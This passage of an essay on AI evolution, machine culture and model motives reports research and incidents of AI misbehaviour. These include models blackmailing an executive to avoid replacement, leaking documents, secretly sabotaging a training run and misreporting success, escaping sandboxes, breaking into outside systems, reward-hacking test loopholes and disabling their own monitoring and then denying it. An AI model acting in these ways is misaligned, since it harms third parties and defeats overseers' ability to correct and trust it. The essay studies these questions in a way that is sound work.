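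Hendrycks also cites aviation, as a model for regulating AI, and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. The two sides therefore agree that rules and customers together can make an industry safer. They disagree about whether this will happen in time with AI. Hendrycks warns that aviation regulations "are written in blood", meaning that many followed fatal accidents.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from technologies such as nuclear reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, whereas they more or less can for a reactor. Engineers also don't fully understand how AI works. Boudry and Friederich reply to the second point that, for most of history, breeders produced useful animals and crops without knowing anything about DNA, although they occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

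Another difference, which may matter more, is that airline passengers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to pay for safety. If a company's AI agent deceives a supplier or breaks into someone else's computer, the customer who bought the agent may benefit, so consumer choice does little to protect the people harmed.

### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether it makes sense to think of an AI as an organism. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts to reduce errors on a task. An animal must survive to reproduce, but training doesn't normally measure whether a network survives. When a product consists of many short-lived models, it isn't clear what would survive.

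Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals and expects selection to produce systems that are useful and pleasing. Such systems could still do great harm. Social media algorithms hold people's attention because their makers optimized them to, and in Drexler's view this has led to addiction and polarization even though no algorithm was pursuing goals of its own.

This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct by default. It is a weaker answer to Hendrycks's example of the AI that is hard to switch off, because companies make that selection after training, when they decide which products to keep. Drexler accepts that companies also choose among finished systems, but assumes they will choose the ones that serve people best.

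Drexler also argues that pessimists bear a heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous, while optimists need only show that some designs stay under control. That may work against someone who thinks danger is built into intelligence, but Hendrycks claims instead that the market may still favor unsafe designs if safe ones cost more or do less.

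### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that seemed likely to sell, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model promised to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task.

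This is selection against bad conduct, much as Boudry and Friederich would expect. It also led some users to say they would switch to Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its frontier training the month before, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. So competition doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and a company with a new product on sale can probably wait longer than one that has fallen behind. Jackson worries most about Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which are trying to catch up.

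OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. This is like retraining a badly behaved dog and then breeding from its parents again. The approach relies partly on the transmission term in the Price equation, so its success depends on how well the correction works.

### Faults that tests miss

Testing only helps developers fix the faults it reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in higher-risk scenarios, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was more likely to stay within its authorized scope in OpenAI's evaluations. But Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that it made unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers and used fake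 accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they show how much can depend on which tests a developer runs. eWeek also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring it. After publication, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to include the statement that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

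A small change to the earlier example shows how this could matter. At the start, 10% of copies evade instructions, but now one in ten of those does so in a way that no test detects. Developers still correct a fifth of the detectable ones each round. The total share of evading copies falls for five rounds, to just under 9%, and then starts to rise. By round 27, undetectable evaders make up more than half of all copies. The detectable share falls throughout, so the developers would see only progress.

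Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection, that an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. They reply that this objection seems to assume the selfishness it sets out to explain, and that the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding. The first reply works against the idea of a scheming machine but not against the example, where the undetectable copies needn't have any plan and could be an accident of training. The second reply is better, because 27 rounds is a long time for a developer to go without inventing a new test. If improved tests began to catch the hidden copies in round ten, when they are about 5% of the population, developers could still reverse their spread by correcting more than about one in six of them each round.

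### Traits that buyers want

Better tests won't help if buyers want the trait in question. GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it could do more without human help, but one of its faults was doing more than people had asked. These may be separate tendencies, but a customer could plausibly pay for the first and tolerate some of the second.

People may also want an AI for its companionship. Hendrycks describes Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot service that acts as a digital girlfriend and was valued at over $1 billion. He expects people who depend on such companions to resist switching them off, even if they become dangerous. An AI that pleaded not to be turned off could also make its owner reluctant to do so, whether or not it felt anything.

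Boudry and Friederich joke that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating breeders with floppy ears and fluffy fur. They think this description adds nothing to the fact that people like cute dogs and choose to breed them. That is reasonable for spaniels, but domestication requires breeders who are willing to stop breeding, and a lonely person may not want to give up an AI companion even if it harms them.

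## What changes when machines produce and select culture, 2023 to 2026

Buyers influence which AIs spread, and AIs also influence which songs, phrases and arguments spread among buyers. This would continue even if every model were obedient.

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Culture*, sort this influence into the three parts of an evolutionary process. Machines add variation when they make something new, such as a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair. They help transmit culture when a chatbot teaches a student what people have written about a subject. They help select culture when a recommender system, the software that fills a social media feed or suggests the next film, shows people some things and not others. Earlier inventions also changed culture in these ways. Gunpowder from China brought new variation to Europe, and the printing press changed transmission. Brinkmann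 and colleagues think AI is changing all three at once. Their paper is a small example of AI's influence on culture, since GPT-4 wrote its conclusion.

### New ideas from machines

A language model learns from human writing, so it may mostly recombine what people already know. Programs that learn by trial and error can move further from human habits. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. By the program's own estimate, one of its moves had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and reached a superhuman level after playing itself 4.9 million times in three days.

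Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own best move. By this measure, human play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply once superhuman programs appeared.

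Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, new moves tended to be worse than familiar ones, by about 0.61 points on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points.

The players seem to have learned something general about the game, rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

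*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how a machine's idea takes hold. The 1,155 paid participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network. Each move won or lost points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. This strategy is hard to discover because people tend to avoid losses.

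The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to copy. They knew that some of these might be machines, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy. In all 15 mixed populations, the strategy spread to at least one person in the next generation, and in nine of them it lasted to the end. By then, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a chain of teachers that began with a machine.

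People still chose which strategies to copy here, and about 87% of them copied the highest scorer they could see. The machines' strategy therefore spread because it visibly worked and people could learn it. People can't learn every machine discovery this way. AlphaFold, a program, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people do, but it has not given scientists a new intuition they could use without it, so they depend on having the program.

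### Machines as go-betweens

Machines also pass on people's ideas and change them along the way. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked ChatGPT to summarize a story, then summarize its own summary, then summarize that second summary. The stories came from five earlier experiments in which people had retold them to each other.

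In its summaries, ChatGPT mostly kept what people had kept. Bad news lasted better than good news, and a student's affair with a professor lasted better than details about the weather. When one story had a man "taking an old woman's bag", the summaries tended to describe him as a thief rather than a helper. ChatGPT kept warnings that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles but dropped remarks about its smell.

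People probably have these preferences because ignoring a threat harmed their ancestors more than ignoring good news did. ChatGPT has no such ancestors, so it must have learned the preferences from human writing. Even a machine without human motives therefore seems to select culture partly by human standards.

The match is far from complete, though. People drop details when they retell a story, but *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) found that they also invented a good deal and sometimes switched to another character's point of view. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites work in which models, unlike people, showed a strong bias towards factual information.

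Much longer chains show what such differences can lead to. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 steps of a Google model, asking it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text was a short news story about the city of Riverside's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived. The city's name always survived, but most of the quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared within a few steps. A reader of the final version would learn about the renovation, but probably not that a councilman expected it to go over budget.

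Another test used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. By the end they all sounded moderately confident, and the variation between them had fallen by 98.5%. A text that began with three views on data privacy ended with fewer than one of them on average. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

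Some of this loss comes from the instruction, since almost any text will shrink if someone asks for the important parts 100 times. The library story went from 195 words to about 50. Few real texts pass through so many models, although most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. But shortening doesn't explain why the texts about sweeteners came to sound alike, because the hesitant ones became more confident and the overconfident ones less so. For the overconfident ones, this may have been an improvement.

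### From chatbots to speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. If people only copied and pasted it, the word would show up in their writing but not in conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked for it in podcasts, and later extended their data to April 2026, for a total of 824,634 episodes of unscripted talk.

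The estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT combines other words that had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT did not particularly favour. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated. In sports podcasts, it was slightly less common than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

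The rise of "delve" did not last. By 2026 it was 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than the estimate. People had begun to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

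People pick up words from each other about as much as they do from chatbots, so a single conversation with a chatbot isn't especially influential. But a person talks to perhaps a few dozen people a week, while hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. It is unclear whether opinions spread as easily as synonyms, because people have no reason to resist a word like "mug" but often have reasons to resist a new opinion.

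### Machines as judges

Recommender systems have been selecting culture since the early days of the internet. One common method finds users with similar histories and suggests to each what the others liked. Such systems depend on human taste, even when their suggestions match it poorly. A language model can instead read two texts and choose between them.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) paired sellers' descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site with descriptions that a model had written for the same products. They asked various models which to recommend, showing each pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it 89% of the time, while people who didn't know which was which chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% for models, 61% for people) and films (70% for models, 58% for people).

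The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the gap for films disappeared when the older GPT-3.5 had written the summaries. Still, the difference for products is too large to dismiss. If it holds up, sellers whose customers shop through AI assistants would have a reason to let a model write their descriptions, even if people like them less. Descriptions would then be selected by a machine's standard, although the machine has no motive in the sale.

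### Agents without people

If machines both produce and select ideas, a culture could in principle develop without people. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an early test by Vallinder and Hughes. Agents played a repeated game in which they could donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the better-performing half survived and gave advice to newcomers. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable trend.

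Selection may have favoured different cultures in different models, or a model may have made a strategy a little kinder or meaner with each rewrite. In the Price equation, the second process would count as transmission, not selection. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two, so the 2026 experiment includes a comparison group without selection.

A much larger test began in January 2026 with the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put its population at about 2.6 million. They found that the agents interacted a lot but hardly influenced one another. Agents did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and no lasting leaders emerged. The agents also had no shared memory of who was influential, so they sometimes named influential figures who did not exist.

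In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of the agents over roughly the same period and reached a different conclusion. In their data, agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Part of the disagreement may come from the two groups measuring different things, since an agent can adopt a forum's style without changing the subjects it prefers to write about. But the two accounts of how agents respond to feedback are hard to reconcile.

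*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted more than 4 million posts on Moltbook after eight months but only about 185,000 active agents, which suggests that most registered agents did very little. Their activity had many of the statistical regularities of human communities, along with some patterns of its own. It is also unclear how much of the activity was due to people. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that machines already have a culture of their own. It may also lack some of the conditions that agents needed to build up a culture in the *TerraLingua* experiment.

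### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most worrying interpretation of these trends. Until now, even a harmful idea could spread only if it appealed to people and left enough of them alive to pass it on, which kept culture roughly compatible with human life.

Machines that write, summarize and recommend could remove this limit. Ideas would then spread partly because they are easy for models to process and reproduce, even if no machine were hostile or cared whether people adopted them.

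When culture escaped genetic selection long ago, human minds took over the selecting, and human minds come with hunger, affection and a dislike of pain. Even if that change did no great harm, as some argue, it is little guide to what happens when human minds no longer do the selecting.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 100 people hold an idea that makes them miserable. In each round half of them give it up, and they persuade nobody else, so after seven rounds fewer than one is left. Now suppose there are also 100 machine copies of the idea, perhaps in articles that some models write and others summarize. In each round, every 100 machine copies become 110 and spread the idea to 30 new people. The number of people who hold it falls to about 73 by the third round and then starts to rise, eventually by 10% a round, even though half of those who hold it still give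 it up each round.

Their rejection can still stop the idea from spreading if it changes what the machines produce. If complaints lead developers to remove one in ten of the new machine copies each round, the 110 becomes 99, and the idea slowly dies out among both machines and people. Something similar happened to "delve", which speakers began to avoid at about the time OpenAI's models stopped favouring it.

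Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. People's fascination with Sydney was a large part of why it spread, so this is not a pure case of machines spreading an idea among themselves. AI companies also noticed and now usually adjust their models to prevent it. But nobody had designed Sydney, and a similar character could still appear in other models after Microsoft had corrected Bing.

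People took years to learn to distrust spam emails. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce and test new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to be wary of them. They also worry that ideologies openly hostile to people could do more damage if machines kept them going.

The argument is weakest in assuming that machines will select by standards very different from ours. The retelling experiments give some reason to doubt this, since ChatGPT had learned the human bias toward threats and gossip. Developers also train models on human ratings, which should keep them close to what people like, though what people like is not always good for them.

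Still, a model that has absorbed human preferences doesn't live with the consequences of acting on them. Someone who takes up a harmful diet will feel ill, and will probably either stop or discourage others by example. A model can recommend the same diet to millions of people without feeling ill, and will stop only if the harm shows up in its data or someone corrects it.

### Print, markets and chatbots

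Many social scientists think this way of talking gives machines too large a role. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what countless buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. People see an agent in the chatbot because they have always found it easier to think in terms of characters, such as Hercules or Peter Rabbit.

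Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, made a related point in an April 2025 blog post. To pass from one mind to another, ideas have always had to take some external form, such as speech, a diagram or a dance. Writing and printing changed that step, and in Shalizi's view language models do the same. If he is right, the ideas still come from people and are still received by people.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chatbots have a cultural agenda, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who don't assume an agenda, because a system can do a lot of harm without being an agent. Farrell and colleagues say that the comparison suggests larger potential effects from AI, and they mention that central banks helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by watching a few key figures and paying little attention to the housing market.

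The comparison with print also overlooks that a language model can choose between texts, such as two product descriptions, which a printing press can't do. Bureaucracies can choose too, but until now they have needed people to work in them.

Farrell and colleagues also wrote in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. That was easier to maintain before OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still calls it a category error to think large models are becoming self-motivated agents. That may be right about their motives, but a system can produce new ideas without motives of its own.

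A more practical reply is that people still choose what they read and pay for, and that the measured effects so far are modest. Go players improved, and podcasters picked up some new words but dropped one when it became embarrassing. Researchers once expected recommendation algorithms to trap people in "filter bubbles" of views like their own, but *Machine Culture* notes that later research gives more weight to users' own choices.

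Small measured effects don't rule out larger ones elsewhere, because it is very hard to tell how culture would have developed without the machines. Brinkmann and colleagues called this an open problem in 2023. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of algorithms on cultural diversity as a question for future research.

Human choice also works better when people can compare the options. In the network game, people could see how each player had scored, so they had good reason to copy the machines. Someone who asks an AI assistant to choose a kettle may see only the one it recommends. If that kettle is bad, they can switch to another assistant, but they are unlikely to find out that the first one passed over a better kettle because a person had written its description.

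## What motives language models turned out to have, 2022 to 2026

The case for worrying about AI assistants assumes that they have no human motives. This assumption is less certain for a language model than for a chess program, because a language model learns from text that people wrote, and most of that text reflects their motives.

### How training shapes a model's tendencies

In pretraining, a model estimates how likely each possible next word in a text is, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more likely. Suppose the text is a novel about a clerk who learns that his boss plans to sack him. He might beg, sulk, or look for another job or a way to blackmail his boss. A model that can't work out which of these fits his character will predict the next page badly, so training pushes it to learn how fear, pride and loyalty lead people to act, which it can do without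 having those motives itself.

Pretraining doesn't give a model a single character, because the model has to learn to continue a saint's diary as well as a swindler's. Developers add the character later. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, learned to play a helpful assistant partly from people's ratings of its answers. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

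Rewards strengthen whatever behavior led to success, even if the developers didn't intend it and the model doesn't want the reward. In a hypothetical example, a model tackles coding problems honestly in 90% of its attempts, and 40% of these succeed. In the other 10% it exploits a loophole in the tests, and 90% of these succeed. If training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the loophole's share of attempts rises to 20% after one round, 36% after two and 56% after three. To reverse the trend, developers would have to catch more than five in nine of the loophole attempts that now succeed.

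### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tendencies that a model picks up in training are just a jumble of contradictory opinions. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

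They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their model, the chance of preferring outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is how much that value varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the better one should win about 84% of the time. The more contradictory the choices, the worse any set of values will fit them.

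The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples contained circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x), compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The largest models also tended to act on their values when they could answer freely. They named their top-ranked option in just over 60% of questions such as which painting they would save from a fire.

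Some of the models' preferences look human. GPT-4o, like people, discounted the future hyperbolically, meaning that a reward lost value quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. More capable models also had values more similar to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping pretraining data.

Other preferences were less welcome. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers also scored outcomes in which an AI replicates by multiplying the copy's relatedness to the model by the reproductive benefit, much as Hamilton's rule multiplies r by b. Models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later, but they also strongly disliked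 gaining power by coercion.

The exchange rates between lives sound more precise than they are. The researchers fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where U(N) is the value the model puts on N lives. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 2.3. If a is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about ten in the other. If a is 0.5, the same gap makes it worth about 100. Modest differences in the fitted values can therefore turn into shocking ratios.

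The questions also gave models no way to answer "neither" or "I don't care". Asking each question with the options in both orders corrects for a model's habit of always picking "A", but makes that habit look the same as real indifference.

More basically, consistency doesn't show whose preferences these are. A good novelist could answer 500 questions as a character without contradicting herself, and developers train models to play a particular character. If these preferences are motives, they are easier to edit than ours. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. They also moved a model's values towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new scenarios too.

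### Models facing replacement

A model's preference matters more if the model acts on it even when doing so harms someone. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. Each model played "Alex", an AI that handled a company's email and had instructions to promote American interests. Alex read that an executive, Kyle, was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had different goals.

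Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The researchers had made blackmail look like the only option. For example, the emails implied that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the board could not be reached. The researchers had also rewritten the scenario repeatedly to get more misconduct from two of the Claude models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office.

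Comparing versions of the test is more informative. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, which suggests that it had been blackmailing to serve its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs.

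Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had served the company well, and others doubted the promise that the new system would have the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

The models also acted against the company when their survival was not at stake. In a further test, the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in operation, but the company was abandoning the goal the model had been given. Every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival, in anywhere from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and each led to some leaks. The goal that put ethical principles first produced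 the fewest, at 2%.

Telling a model not to do these things helped only partly. Direct instructions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. When the researchers asked it to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

### Retraining on better stories

Anthropic later looked for the cause. Its training might have rewarded this kind of conduct by accident, or it might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why*, by the company's researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), mostly favours the second explanation. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very little in which the model used tools such as email. The paper argues that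 the model treated the office scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. Much of what it had learned about AIs probably came from science fiction.

If so, training on different stories should help. In one experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

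Giving the model about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than expected. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues matched their best results with such examples using a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a person faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

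Training on human writing seems to pass on both scruples and ambition, and later training affects which of them shows up in a given situation. This partly explains how training on human writing could appear to pass on scruples but not ambition.

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the original evaluation. A zero on a known test is limited evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

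### New models, new scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for other kinds of trouble in newer models. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans to train a system in a way that may leave it unable to report on its own states, including to say that it withdraws consent. The agent has already objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it.

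The researchers ran this test 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it made the training ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But every model overrode its instructions at least twice, usually by pausing or altering the work and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs.

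The motive here resembles concern for another being, or perhaps solidarity; no model was protecting itself. But the scenario supplied much of that motive, since the model found messages in which it had supposedly raised the objection weeks earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, although it secretly sabotaged the work at about the same rate in the other eight.

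Another scenario casts doubt on whether the motives last, because GPT-5.5's behavior is hard to describe as a settled preference for loyalty or honesty. The model worked for a founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from the accounts, but refused to invent the board's approval. In another, it reported him to the lawyer and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop.

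Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures, often tailoring the details to particular models, and warn against ranking models by these rates.

### Conduct outside staged tests

In some real incidents, AI agents have behaved in ways that look surprisingly human. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A person who did this would probably be acting out of hurt pride, but the agent may have had only a task to finish and many examples of how people behave online.

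More serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

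In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

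The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in about 88% when the signs that it was real were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of runs in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon the plan every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

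Once the model had started something, it tended to continue. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays when given just before its next step, but in 40% when three steps had passed in between. Anthropic found the same "momentum effect" in the other two incidents it studied closely.

In one of these, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and in replays a clear note forbidding access eliminated the attacks. In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session going, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. Its repeated attempts to quit suggest that it had no strong drive to stay in operation.

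Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what had happened. But when researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers if they described the question as private and in 13% otherwise, which fits that finding less well. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although it has given METR, an outside research group, access to investigate independently.

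Training probably contributed. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. Employees found a version without this training much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks that leaving the training out was a mistake. Anthropic chose convenience over caution, which is close to the selection that Hendrycks warned about. But the company has since trained against the fault with some success. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

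### OpenAI's persistent agents

OpenAI described similar trouble in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). A model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and the company paused internal access to it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a job went on, and that training them to remember kept them compliant for longer. Some of the misconduct may therefore have been closer to forgetting instructions than to defying them.

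Two cases from October are more puzzling. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent was told not to send messages during a search, and took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Another was moving a program and removed its monitoring to match an example it was copying. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The second then falsely told the user that it had not removed anything.

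OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Eagerness could explain why the agents disabled their monitoring, but it explains the false denial less well, unless the agent had lost track of its own changes or was giving the answer a user would like to hear.

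### A story, a goal or a stubborn worker

Séb Krier of Google thinks people read too much into such behaviour. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Krier's view is that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will say what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. Anthropic's retraining experiments support this quite well, since a change of name or training on better stories changed what the models did.

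Boudry adds that a language model in use has nothing at stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no idea what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the patterns fool birds.

That fairly describes a finished model answering one user, but it leaves out training, where success affects what the next version will do. In the coding example, use of the loophole spread through the model's behaviour because it worked, and a lie that fooled the grader could spread in the same way. Boudry replies that companies retrain models that deceive people, but retraining corrects only the deception their tests detect.

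Another objection is that role-play is not reassuring once the model has access to real email. The Next Web makes this point about blackmail, which harms the victim just as much whether or not the model is playing a role.

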